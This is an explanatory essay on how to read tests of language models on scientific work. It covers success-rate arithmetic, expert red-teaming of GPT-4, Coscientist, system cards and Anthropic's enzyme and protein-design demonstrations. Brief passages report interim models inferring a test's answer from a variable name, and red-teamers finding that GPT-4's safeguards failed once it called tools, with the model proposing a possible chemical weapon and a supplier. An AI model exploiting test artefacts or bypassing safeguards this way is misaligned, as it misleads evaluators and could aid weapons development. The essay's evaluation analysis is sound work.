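# Testing language models on scientific research: why expert impressions and published demonstrations can disagree

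## How two true reports about the same model can disagree

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to answer or continue text a user gives it. Developers, universities and government institutes test these models on scientific work, such as answering exam-style questions, planning experiments, writing analysis code and taking a research project from idea to paper. The results often seem to conflict. Specialists who try a model before its release report that it fails at the work of their field, and then a paper or a company announcement shows a model of the same generation doing that sort of work. Both reports can be accurate, and much of the explanation is arithmetic, although one side may also be wrong or overselling.

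Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts, where an attempt is one independent run from the first prompt to the final output. A specialist tries ten times. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the specialist will probably report, in good faith, that the model can't do the task. Another team runs the same model on the same task a hundred times. Their chance of getting at least one success to publish is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Neither report is false, but readers of the team's paper need to know the total number of attempts, because a reported success could come from a model that succeeds 5% of the time or 95% of the time. The specialist would have needed to run the model 59 times, and read and check the output by hand, to have a 95% chance of seeing even one success.

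The specialist in this example is red-teaming, which means probing a model by invitation, usually before release, to find out what it can do and what harm it could enable. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that when the company wants to find new risks, it often gives outside experts open-ended instructions and lets them explore. The experts write up pairs of prompts and outputs, with a risk level and notes. This is a sensible way to find problems that no existing test covers, but it yields a success rate only if someone also counts the attempts. The chemistry testing of GPT-4, described in the next section, was red-teaming of this kind. The other team's paper is a demonstration, a published account of a model or system succeeding at a particular task.

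### Success rates and repeated attempts

A model has a success rate on a task, rather than a fixed result, mostly because it chooses each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. Turning the randomness down doesn't eliminate the variation. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on every task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the provider allowed it. The agents (models with tools, acting over many steps) still often failed tasks they had solved before. The paper attributes the variation that remains at zero to factors such as rounding in the arithmetic and server load.

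Write p for the success rate. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the chance that every one of the k attempts succeeds is

pass^k = p^k.

If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (pass@10 = 1 − 0.7^10) and about a 3% chance of solving it three times out of three (pass^3 = 0.3^3). An advertiser could report 97% and a critic 3%, and both figures would be correct.

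| Success rate (p) | At least one success in 10 attempts (pass@10) | All 3 attempts succeed (pass^3) | All 10 attempts succeed (pass^10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| 30% | 97% | 2.7% | under 0.001% |
| 75% | over 99.9% | 42% | 5.6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97% | 90% |

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed the second, newer measure, pass^k, in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, where a customer needs the right refund every time. They saw pass@k as a measure of discovery, suited to work like programming, where automatic tests can pick the one good answer from many bad ones. Whether such tests are available matters a lot in science. If a model offers ten hypotheses and one is right, a pass@10 of 97% is of little use to a researcher who would need a year in the laboratory to learn which one.

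Testers don't know p in advance, so they estimate pass@k and pass^k from a record of n attempts with c successes. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) notes that using c/n for p in the pass@k formula gives a figure that is too low on average, and it counts groups of k attempts instead. Suppose a model succeeds in 6 of 20 attempts. There are 1,140 ways to pick three of the 20 attempts, and 364 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 364/1,140, or 68% (using c/n gives 66%). Of the same 1,140 groups, 20 consist entirely of successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 1.8%.

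All of this assumes that the attempts are independent, and in practice they often aren't. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states the condition as separate draws from the model for the same prompt. A tester who asks ten times in one long chat breaks this condition, because the model's earlier wrong answers become part of its input. An agent that finds files left over from its previous run breaks it too, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) limits the estimates to cases where earlier attempts leave the outside state unchanged for later ones. Attempts can also share a fault. If somebody forgot to supply the data file, we learn about as much from ten failures as from one. With a clumsy prompt, the ten attempts may still be independent, but the p they measure is the success rate with that prompt.

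Averages can also mislead. Results on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) are usually reported as a single success rate, but Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) point out in *More Bang for the Buck* that each problem has its own p, and that pass@k for the whole set is the average of the problems' separate pass@k values. If a model succeeds 60% of the time on half the problems and never on the others, its average success rate is 30%, as before. But pass@10 is now 50% instead of 97%, because retries don't help on the problems it never solves, and pass^3 is 11% instead of 3%. A specialist whose own problem is one of those will see the model fail every time, even though it scores 30% on the benchmark.

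### Ever, how often, and whether to rely on it

People use the word "capability" to mean three different things: whether a system can ever do a task, how often it succeeds, and whether a user can rely on it. Somebody worried about misuse may care mostly about the first, since one success might be enough to do damage. A laboratory deciding whether to let a system run its analyses overnight cares about the last.

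The answers can be very far apart for a single model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each model tried every task 20 times, with a fresh copy of the databases for each attempt. These are business tasks, not scientific ones, but few tests repeat each task so many times. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.93% all twenty times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best average, 66.5%, and completed 47.53% of the tasks every time. Its average was only about 15 points higher than Qwen's, but a user could safely hand over about four times as many tasks to it.

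These figures also show that one average can mislead. If Qwen had a 51.7% chance of success on every task, it would get about two tasks in a million right twenty times in a row. It actually does so on over a tenth of tasks, so there must be many tasks that it almost always gets right and others that it almost never does.

A "no" to the question of whether a model can ever do a task is never quite final. More attempts might produce a success, and so might better elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings under which a model does its best. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques that include prompts that break a task into steps, access to a command line or the internet, several copies of a model criticising one another, and generating many answers and then choosing the best. This last technique applies pass@k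 in practice, provided that somebody or something can choose the best answer. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, so there is no clear point at which the effort is enough. "The model cannot do this" is therefore best read as "we could not get the model to do this with this much effort", and the report should state how much effort was made.

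Relying on a model also requires more than a high p. Rabanser and colleagues also ask whether a system copes with reworded instructions, whether its stated confidence gives any warning of failure, and how much damage its failures do. They note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant whose work a person checks, but unacceptable working on its own. Over 24 months of model releases, they found that accuracy rose considerably while overall reliability improved only slightly. This finding comes from two benchmarks, neither of them about scientific research, with one software set-up for each. It is still a reason not to assume that dependability rises as much as the success rate.

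### Four ways for two reports to differ

In the opening example, only the number of attempts and what each side had to report differed. Real reports usually differ in more ways, which can include the system tested, the task, the selection of what gets reported, and the standard of success.

Two reports can name the same product but test different systems. One chemist might type a question into a free chat window, while another gives the paid version of the model a Python interpreter, a literature search and an afternoon to work. The second chemist has added a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and the means to act over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that a test of an agent is always a test of the harness and model together. Red-teamers may also be working with an unfinished product. Ahmad and colleagues say that early versions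 without the later rounds of training are harder to use and generally don't show the full extent of what the model could do.

Reports can also disagree because published tests often use older models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and found the median paper 10.45 points behind the best model publicly available at the time of the test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are about 8 points apart on this scale. The exact size of the lag is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests, so the audit had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that do give a date and whose models have a score on the index, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Yet about half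 of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit didn't rerun any of the tests, so it doesn't show how many of the failures a newer model would have avoided.

Two reports can use the same name for different tasks. For example, two groups might both report on whether a model "can do protein biology" when one gave it multiple-choice questions and the other asked it to work out why a student's purification produced no protein, using only the student's untidy notes. The AI Security Institute runs both automated question tests and experiments in which people attempt a scientific task with a model's help, and it describes the question tests as easier to deploy but harder to interpret. Sometimes the task is broken. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model scores 0% over many attempts, the most likely explanation is a faulty task or grader.

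Selective reporting means publishing some results and leaving out others because of how they turned out, and it can mislead readers even when nobody is hiding anything. If twenty research groups each try a model once on an open problem, with a 5% chance of success apiece, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. A group that succeeds can write a paper truthfully saying that the model solved the problem on the first attempt, while the others return to their own work without reporting their failures. Testers can also select failures, for example by posting only the silliest of fifty answers, which accurately reports that answer but doesn't show how the model usually performs.

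Finally, two reports can disagree because they use different standards of success. Suppose a model proposes a new coating for solar panels, and the coating works in the laboratory. The developer and a materials scientist agree on every fact about the coating, but the developer counts it as a success, while the scientist counts it as a failure because the ordinary coating is cheaper and lasts longer. Under a lax standard, unfinished work can also pass as a success. In the tests by Li and colleagues, many failed attempts ended cleanly after a series of valid actions, and only a check of the databases showed that the job was incomplete. The equivalent in research would be a tidy manuscript with a wrong result, and there is no database to check that result against.

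Most actual disagreements have several of these causes, and a reader can tell them apart only if the reports contain enough detail. The minimum record in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes the task, the versions, the budget, the prompts, the tools, the memory, the method of checking and the point at which a human steps in. Published work reports far less than this. Of the papers Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, 18.4% stated when the test took place.

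## Expert testing before release

Since 2022, OpenAI has brought in outside experts before its major releases. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company's staff first list what they don't know about a new model and which harms worry them, then look for people who know those fields. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, they prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility that the model would act on its own or seek power. The company suggests that scientists consider broad questions about where the model makes risky work faster, cheaper or possible with less training, and where its mistakes would be dangerous if somebody relied on them.

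Murgia (2023), in *OpenAI's red team*, reported that about 50 experts tested GPT-4 over six months. Most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Each expert spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, which is little time to measure how often it succeeds at a task. If a chemist needs half an hour to run an attempt and check the output, ten hours is enough for 20 attempts, and a model that succeeds 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing all of them. Spending all ten hours on one task would also leave the chemist no time to look for new risks in others.

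Testers may get a model that hasn't yet been trained to refuse requests, one with some or all of its safeguards, or the finished product. They may type into a chat window, send prompts with code, or use a platform that shows several outputs side by side. This affects what they can notice. For example, someone using a chat window sees one answer at a time and may never learn that the model would have answered the same prompt differently on another try.

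Testers send their notes to OpenAI's staff, who check the findings against company policy and decide which ones need a new safeguard or an automated test. The staff also choose some for the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. A system card therefore includes only findings that a tester chose to record and the company chose to publish. Security is a further reason to leave out findings about weapons. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, quotes Sarah Shoker, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the GPT-4 card, on the need to inform well-meaning readers without informing bad actors. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders cannot work out how often any given result occurred.

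### Andrew White changes his mind twice

Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, joined the GPT-4 red team in August 2022. He had co-written a short article on what language models might do for chemistry, and hardly anybody else was working on the subject. About two years later he told the story from memory on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*. He wasn't sure when each OpenAI model had been available.

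GPT-4 spooked White in the first month. He asked it how to make nerve agents, and it gave coherent, step-by-step answers that looked convincing. Then he drew the chemical structures, followed the atoms from one step to the next, and found that the model had made the chemistry up. It couldn't keep track of how atoms move between molecules. White decided that it was "really good at bullshitting", and for the next two months or so he thought it was only a nice incremental improvement.

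Around the end of November, White began connecting the model to tools using ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and calling software. He changed his mind again when the model made good progress after it had to use tools to alter a molecule instead of rewriting the molecule itself. He also found that the safeguards OpenAI was building had no effect once the model was calling tools. White told Murgia that GPT-4, when connected to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers, suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and found a place to make it. Murgia reports no test of the compound, so we don't know whether it would work as a weapon.

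The GPT-4 system card describes a harmless version of this work. It doesn't name the red teamer, but the set-up closely resembles White's. GPT-4 had tools to search papers and the web, look up molecules, propose feasible changes to a compound and check whether a supplier sold the result. It used them to find compounds that were similar to a leukaemia drug and available to buy. OpenAI gave only this example and didn't report the number of attempts.

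The model need not have improved between White's second impression and his third. He had seen it make impossible changes to molecules, and now a separate program proposed the changes. If asked in early November whether GPT-4 could do chemistry, he would probably have said no, and he would have been right about the system he was testing.

### Coscientist

Chemists at Carnegie Mellon University, led by Gabe Gomes, connected GPT-4 to a laboratory robot in a system called Coscientist and published the results in *Nature* in 2023. One copy of GPT-4 acts as a planner with four commands: search the web, run Python code, look up technical manuals, or carry out an experiment.

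Stoughton's *Meet 'Coscientist,' your AI lab partner* describes Coscientist's hardest test. The team asked it to perform Suzuki and Sonogashira reactions, which use palladium to join carbon atoms and are common in drug development. It had a liquid-handling robot and a plate of chemicals, some of which belonged in only one of the two reactions. Coscientist read about the reactions, mostly on Wikipedia, picked the ingredients, calculated the volumes and wrote code for the robot. The code contained a wrong command for the device that heats and shakes the samples, so Coscientist looked up the manual, fixed the code and tried again. Daniil Boiko, who designed most of the system, then analysed the samples and found signs of both expected products.

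Stoughton writes that Coscientist managed this "on the first try". That is fair if a try means a whole run, including the correction, but a reader might easily think nothing went wrong. People also moved the plates by hand, though they made none of the decisions. In a simpler test, Coscientist had to work out which wells held red, yellow and blue liquid, and the researchers had to give it a hint about how colours absorb light. When they repeated the planning of the palladium reactions, Coscientist chose different ingredients from run to run, but it never put a chemical in the wrong reaction.

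The team also compared models with and without web search. Each model wrote procedures for making seven well-known compounds, and the researchers marked them from 1 to 5, with anything below 3 a failure. No model without search got ibuprofen right. GPT-4 with search barely passed for ibuprofen, but got full marks in every trial for four other compounds, including aspirin. It did worse than some of the other models on ethyl acetate and benzoic acid, which are very common compounds. The researchers marked the procedures on paper and acknowledged that another marker might have given different scores. Still, much as in White's experience, GPT-4 wrote bad chemistry from memory and did much better when it could look things up.

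The table applies the four differences from the previous section to White's two later impressions and to Coscientist.

| | White before adding tools | White with tools | Coscientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Early GPT-4 on its own | Early GPT-4 with search, molecule and catalogue tools | GPT-4 with search, code, manuals and a robot |
| Task | Write out the steps to make a compound | Find similar compounds for sale | Run two well-documented reactions |
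| What readers see | His overall impression | One worked example | Six kinds of task chosen by the team, some repeated |
| Standard of success | The atoms add up at every step | The compound is on sale | The expected product appears |

White's results and Coscientist's barely contradict each other. The difference in systems probably matters most, but the tasks also differ a lot. Coscientist had the right chemicals available and a Wikipedia article on each reaction, so its success is only weak evidence that GPT-4 could plan an unpublished synthesis. White's tracing of atoms doesn't show whether GPT-4 could operate a robot. The standards differ too. A chemist checking a written plan can reject it for one bad step, while an instrument can detect the product even if the reaction made too little to be useful.

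### A tester who stayed unimpressed

Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours testing GPT-4, mostly in a version without safety training. She looked at whether the model could help with disinformation, hacking, and poisoning data that military systems depend on. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin. Two weeks later, Murgia quoted her as saying that she hadn't expected such a detailed how-to when she asked about a cyberattack on military systems.

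These remarks are easy to reconcile. Kahn wanted to know whether GPT-4 was much more dangerous than Google, and an answer can be surprisingly detailed without giving an attacker much that a search wouldn't. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the model could shorten the time people spend on research into weapons. Both the reassurance and the warning are comparisons with other methods, but Gaulkin reports no rigorous test of GPT-4's speed against them. Both seem to rest on testers' impressions, and a tool can seem more or less helpful than it is.

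However, Kahn thought the risk would need to be reassessed if somebody connected the model to other systems, which is what had changed White's mind. Gaulkin couldn't establish whether the other weapons experts had been able to try that.

### Does open-ended probing find what fixed tests miss?

The usual argument for red-teaming is that it can find problems nobody has thought to write a test for. For example, testers of GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice when it answered. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which writes data as a string of ordinary characters. OpenAI then built tests for the voice problem, and for whether one model could encrypt or compress a text and another could recover it. White's discovery that safeguards failed once the model used tools is another example.

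An expert also sees kinds of error that a score wouldn't show. White noticed that models were quite good at explaining the rules of a reaction or reasoning about a molecule's properties, but bad at counting atoms and electrons. He found this backwards, because one would expect a machine to count correctly. A tester who didn't know chemistry would probably have read the good explanation and trusted the rest of the answer.

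However, we can't tell from successful discoveries how much the testers missed. White nearly missed his own most important result, because he didn't try tools until he had been on the project for about three months. Most of the experts had 40 hours at most. If he had stopped in early November, OpenAI would have had a report from a competent chemist saying there was little to worry about. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that a finding can go out of date when the developer changes the model. This happened during the GPT-4 tests, when Kahn and other security testers saw the answers become considerably safer over the months.

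Fixed tests can produce surprises too, as free exploration does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed test in which a model gets five candidate proteins and must work out which bind to a target. Exactly one does, but the model isn't supposed to know that. When OpenAI analysed the transcripts, it found that some interim versions had inferred this from a variable name containing "single_true". Nobody had written the test to catch this. So the defence seems right that someone has to look at outputs without a checklist, but those outputs can come from a fixed test, where the number of attempts is known.

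### Experts as question-writers and markers

When White tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, others were already running benchmarks on it, including a set from FutureHouse, the research organisation he co-founded, so he could try wilder ideas. The model came close to completing them but got stuck on about one step. White thought it might get past such missteps if he ran it 32 times and took the most common answer, but he hadn't had the chance to try. This would help only if the model got the step right more often than it made any particular mistake, and a tester can't tell whether it does from watching a few attempts.

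Developers now treat expert impressions as one kind of evidence among several. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports expert red-teaming alongside automated tests and uplift trials, which measure how much more people achieve with the model's help than without it. Anthropic couldn't rule out a dangerous amount of uplift from the evidence as a whole, so it released the model under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 also list expert red-teaming, along with further testing with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

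The number of experts can be very small. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, mentions two specialists in defence against chemical weapons. They found the model useful as a force multiplier, meaning it makes a person's existing efforts go further, but not capable of novel insights. The same model scored 0.574 on an automated virology test, level with earlier models or slightly above them. The experts' judgement and the test score aren't directly comparable, because the experts were assessing chemistry and the test was about viruses.

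OpenAI's card for Astra, which it released in September 2026, instead compares the model's score with those of experts who take the same tests.

| Test | Experts who took it | Score to beat | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 19 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
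| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 12 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | Not stated | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

For the first three tests, the score to beat is roughly that of an expert at the 80th percentile. For the last, it is the score the experts' most common answer to each question would get. Comparing the model with these scores is a big improvement on asking a tester whether it seems good, although the 80th percentile of 12 people depends on two or three of their scores. The tests also compare written answers, and a scientist who does badly on paper may still be able to rescue an experiment in the lab.

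The two columns of Astra scores differ because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some biology questions or answer them only in part. Whether Astra passes the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are scored. Leaving out the refused questions would give it a score of about 86%. Other models also refuse questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its tests. Red-teamers run into the same behaviour and can mistake a deliberately incomplete answer for ignorance.

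Experts also write the test questions. For the test on unpublished protocols, scientists wrote down 52 procedures they had used in the laboratory, then introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. Other experts reviewed the 156 questions. OpenAI can now use these specialists' knowledge of what goes wrong to test every new model. OpenAI also worked with industry experts to design GPT-Rosalind-5.5, its life sciences model, and to evaluate it on a series of benchmarks.

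Experts sometimes also help set the thresholds for a test. OpenAI surveyed 14 experts when choosing thresholds for three new tests of biological prediction, and admitted that the choice was difficult. Astra scored below all three thresholds, but that result depends partly on the experts' judgement of where danger begins.

Judging the answers is getting harder too. Ahmad and colleagues expected this, because a tester has to know more to assess a more capable model. When SecureBio tested Astra on evading biosecurity screening, a version without the usual refusals gave the first response SecureBio had seen that earned full credit on both marking criteria. Its expert reviewers then raised concerns about the answer's efficiency and reliability, which left it uncertain whether the plan would work in practice. The overall score hardly moved, from 0.726 for the equivalent version of the previous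 model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 0.728. OpenAI could have truthfully reported only the full-credit answer or only the nearly unchanged score, but to its credit it published both, along with the reviewers' doubts.

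## Published demonstrations of AI research

Coscientist carried out reactions that chemists already knew well. In 2026, AI companies have announced results that they say are new, including an enzyme system and a solution to a famous problem in mathematics. Readers need to know how many attempts the company made, what people contributed and how the result was checked. For a claim of discovery, they also need to know whether somebody else had already found the result, and whether the model had access to it through its training data or a search.

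### Anthropic's enzyme system

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) appeared on 23 September, together with a preprint that outside scientists had not yet reviewed. The system comes from bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner protein, and an array (a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA). The array and the genes for the two proteins lie close together. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the cell copies the array into short RNAs, which guide an enzyme to the site it cuts. Anthropic named the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases, and doesn't yet know what it does.

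*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why researchers would use a language model to search sequence databases. Ordinary software can sort billions of sequences, but only by features that somebody specified beforehand. Biologists therefore look through the results themselves for anything odd, and they can't keep up with databases that double every four years. The team wanted to know whether a model could notice oddities as well as sort sequences.

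*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Claude, working from one brief, searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new reverse transcriptase systems. For each task, one agent running Claude Mythos 5 did the work and another reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 agent sessions. The agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read.

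SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco* describes how a supervising agent sent a second agent to check the DNA just in front of the genes that encode an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The instructions didn't mention repeats. The second agent loaded the DNA as plain text, in the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote that it could see a repeat array by eye. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the pattern with known systems and searched the literature before it wrote its report.

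### Ten more searches

The 950 agents worked on different parts of one job, so the successful search counts as one attempt, not 950. Anthropic then made ten more attempts. SMARTmania reports that in nearly all of them the agents reached the same group of enzymes. But they never loaded the DNA in front of the genes, so they missed the array all ten times. When the team gave the sequence directly to the most capable models, the models recognised the array in at least 90% of trials.

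To find ART, an agent has to decide to read one particular stretch of DNA and then recognise the array in it. The models are very good at recognising the array, but the agents read that DNA in only one of eleven searches. A laboratory that used the sequence as a test question would report a success rate of at least 90%, while one that ran the full search ten times could report that Claude can't find ART.

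How much the ten failures count against the original result depends on how similar the searches were. SMARTmania describes them as repeats of the whole search, but doesn't give their length, the number of agents or the exact instructions. The array came from a side task, so if the repeats were shorter, the agents had less time to open side tasks and the comparison understates Claude's success rate. If they were full repeats, the original search looks lucky. The original result also needs some caution because Anthropic would probably not have repeated the search ten times if it had found nothing interesting. A later section gives the success rates that fit these numbers.

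Anthropic could probably raise the success rate a lot by telling agents in the brief to read the DNA beside every unusual enzyme. That change would make sense for a laboratory that wants more enzymes, but it would weaken the claim that Claude noticed something nobody had told it to look for.

The ten searches may also have found other things worth studying, since SMARTmania reports only that they missed this one. ART was the subject of one of the original search's 19 reports, and judging how well the agents pick candidates would require knowing what became of the other 18. Few demonstrations include repeats, and Anthropic deserves credit for running and publishing these, since they make its result look less dependable.

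### What people did, and what they confirmed

Anthropic describes the discovery as made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists chose reverse transcriptases as the subject and, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, gave five examples of the enzymes. The article, which first ran in The New York Times, adds that the scientists did not describe their precise prompts. It is therefore hard to judge how high-level the direction was, because prompts can steer a search considerably without naming the answer.

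Human scientists led the follow-up analysis of ART after the report. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* notes that they also carry out all the experiments in Anthropic's laboratory. Yoon and colleagues' careful conclusion, that models can detect anomalies on their own and "initiate biological discoveries", fits the evidence better than the headline does.

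Some parts of the result are much better supported than others. The array is visible in the DNA sequence as 3 to 21 copies of the repeat. Anthropic's scientists also found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of separate short RNAs. Constantin writes that in published data from a *Staphylococcus* phage, these made up as much as 8% of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus that makes so much of something probably uses it. However, the team hasn't shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs.

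ART only partly resembles CRISPR. It has none of the *cas* genes that CRISPR systems carry nearby, and the gaps between its repeats are 120 to 220 letters long, compared with about 30 in CRISPR. Anthropic justifies the comparison by arguing that only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to study ART but weak evidence that it edits genes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised that possibility at the UN Security Council on the day of the announcement, though he called the finding preliminary. Feng Zhang of MIT, a CRISPR pioneer, was more restrained in remarks that Anthropic released, calling the identification of the repeats "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

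### Had somebody already found it?

The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the company acknowledges earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claims only that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the array and the partner protein as parts of a larger system. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* names one of the earlier studies, a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that apparently came very close to the same finding. It described a reverse transcriptase in a giant phage called MarsHill, along with a region beside it that doesn't code for a protein.

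Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the reporters that he first came across the enzymes in 2022, in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages, and that he and his colleagues had studied them for four years under the nickname "jumbotrons". He is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that includes the enzymes. He also says that his group worked out the array and the partner protein more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, though they haven't published this. The Irish Times quotes Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, as saying that he and others had talked with Mestre about these systems for years.

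If all of this is right, ART was new to the published literature but not to several people in the field, who had reached much the same finding without a 949-session search, although it took them much longer than 21 hours. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, so Anthropic's claim may stand.

Mestre's more serious concern is that Claude may have learned about ART from him. For three years he and his colleagues had used Anthropic's models to write code, draft manuscripts and do administrative work. He had given Claude drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript on jumbotrons, and he suspects that Anthropic used this material to train later models. He was also struck that Anthropic's agents had looked at the same 2022 experiment on phage RNA that his group had analysed a year earlier, in unpublished work shared with Claude. The New York Times reviewed messages, figures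 and other records from Mestre, which seem to show that Claude was extensively involved in his research.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biology team has no access to them. Mestre accepts that he can't be sure. He said that coincidences happen and that everyone in the field does more or less the same things. According to Hindustan Times, Amodei said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system, which makes a coincidence somewhat easier to believe. The shared dataset isn't strong evidence against a coincidence, because anyone who wanted to know whether the array was active would need an experiment that recorded the RNA of a jumbo phage during infection, and there may be few of those.

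The ten repeat searches count against the idea that Claude had learned the answer in training. If it had learned that these enzymes sit beside a repeat array, the agents would have had a good reason to read the DNA there, but they reached the enzymes in nearly every search and didn't read it. A faint memory could still have influenced the one search that succeeded. Yoon and colleagues also trace the recognition to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA, which suggests that the model detected the pattern in the sequence it was given. Their explanation covers how the agent recognised the array, but Mestre's suspicion could equally be about why an agent opened that stretch of DNA in the first place, the step missing from the ten repeat searches.

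Anthropic's denial also covers only private conversations. The 2021 paper, and perhaps the patent filing, could have been in Claude's training data or come up in a literature search. Either document could help an agent find the enzyme, but the agents found it almost every time anyway.

Nobody outside Anthropic can currently settle the matter, because that would require the exact prompts, the full transcripts of the successful search, and an independent check of whether Mestre's drafts are in the training data. Anthropic is expected to sell shares to the public and has an interest in the discovery being Claude's, while Mestre has an interest in defending his own priority. He has since begun to wind down his projects with Claude.

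### A campaign with a denominator

Five weeks before the enzyme announcement, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reported a demonstration that is much easier to interpret. Claude had to design minibinders, which are small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target, so this is an early step in some drug research. Claude chose where on each target to bind, ran existing specialist programs to generate designs, and chose which designs to test. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made the proteins and measured whether they bound.

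Of 1,320 designs, 354 (about 27%) bound their targets. Claude produced at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets. Anthropic reports the total number of designs, so readers can see that nearly three quarters failed. It also breaks the results down by model and set-up, and the table includes the limits it placed on computing time.

| Model and set-up | Reported targets | Limit on specialist computing | Designs that bound |
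|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 13 | 12,500 GPU-hours in total | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 13 | 12,500 GPU-hours in total | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, a separate 24-hour limit for each target | 15 | 2,500 GPU-hours per target | 35.1% |

Anthropic presents the rise from 26.7% to 35.1% as the benefit of letting Mythos Preview focus on one target at a time. That may be right, but the focused runs were also allowed over two and a half times as much computing per target, and they included two targets that the joint sessions didn't. The comparison can't separate the effect of focus from that of a bigger computing budget.

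Much like pass@k, "14 of 15 targets" is a more flattering measure, because one binder from any model or set-up is enough for a target to count as a success. Claude made 30 designs per target in each set-up, so a target tested in all three had 90 chances. BBF-14, a protein that doesn't exist in nature, counts as a success with three binders out of 90. Only Opus 4.8 produced a binder for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation and the target of the drug Humira, and Anthropic doesn't know why the generally stronger Mythos Preview failed. For maltose-binding protein, none of the 90 designs was confirmed to bind. Hit rates for single targets ranged from 0% to 90%, so the overall rate of 27% is a poor guide to any one protein.

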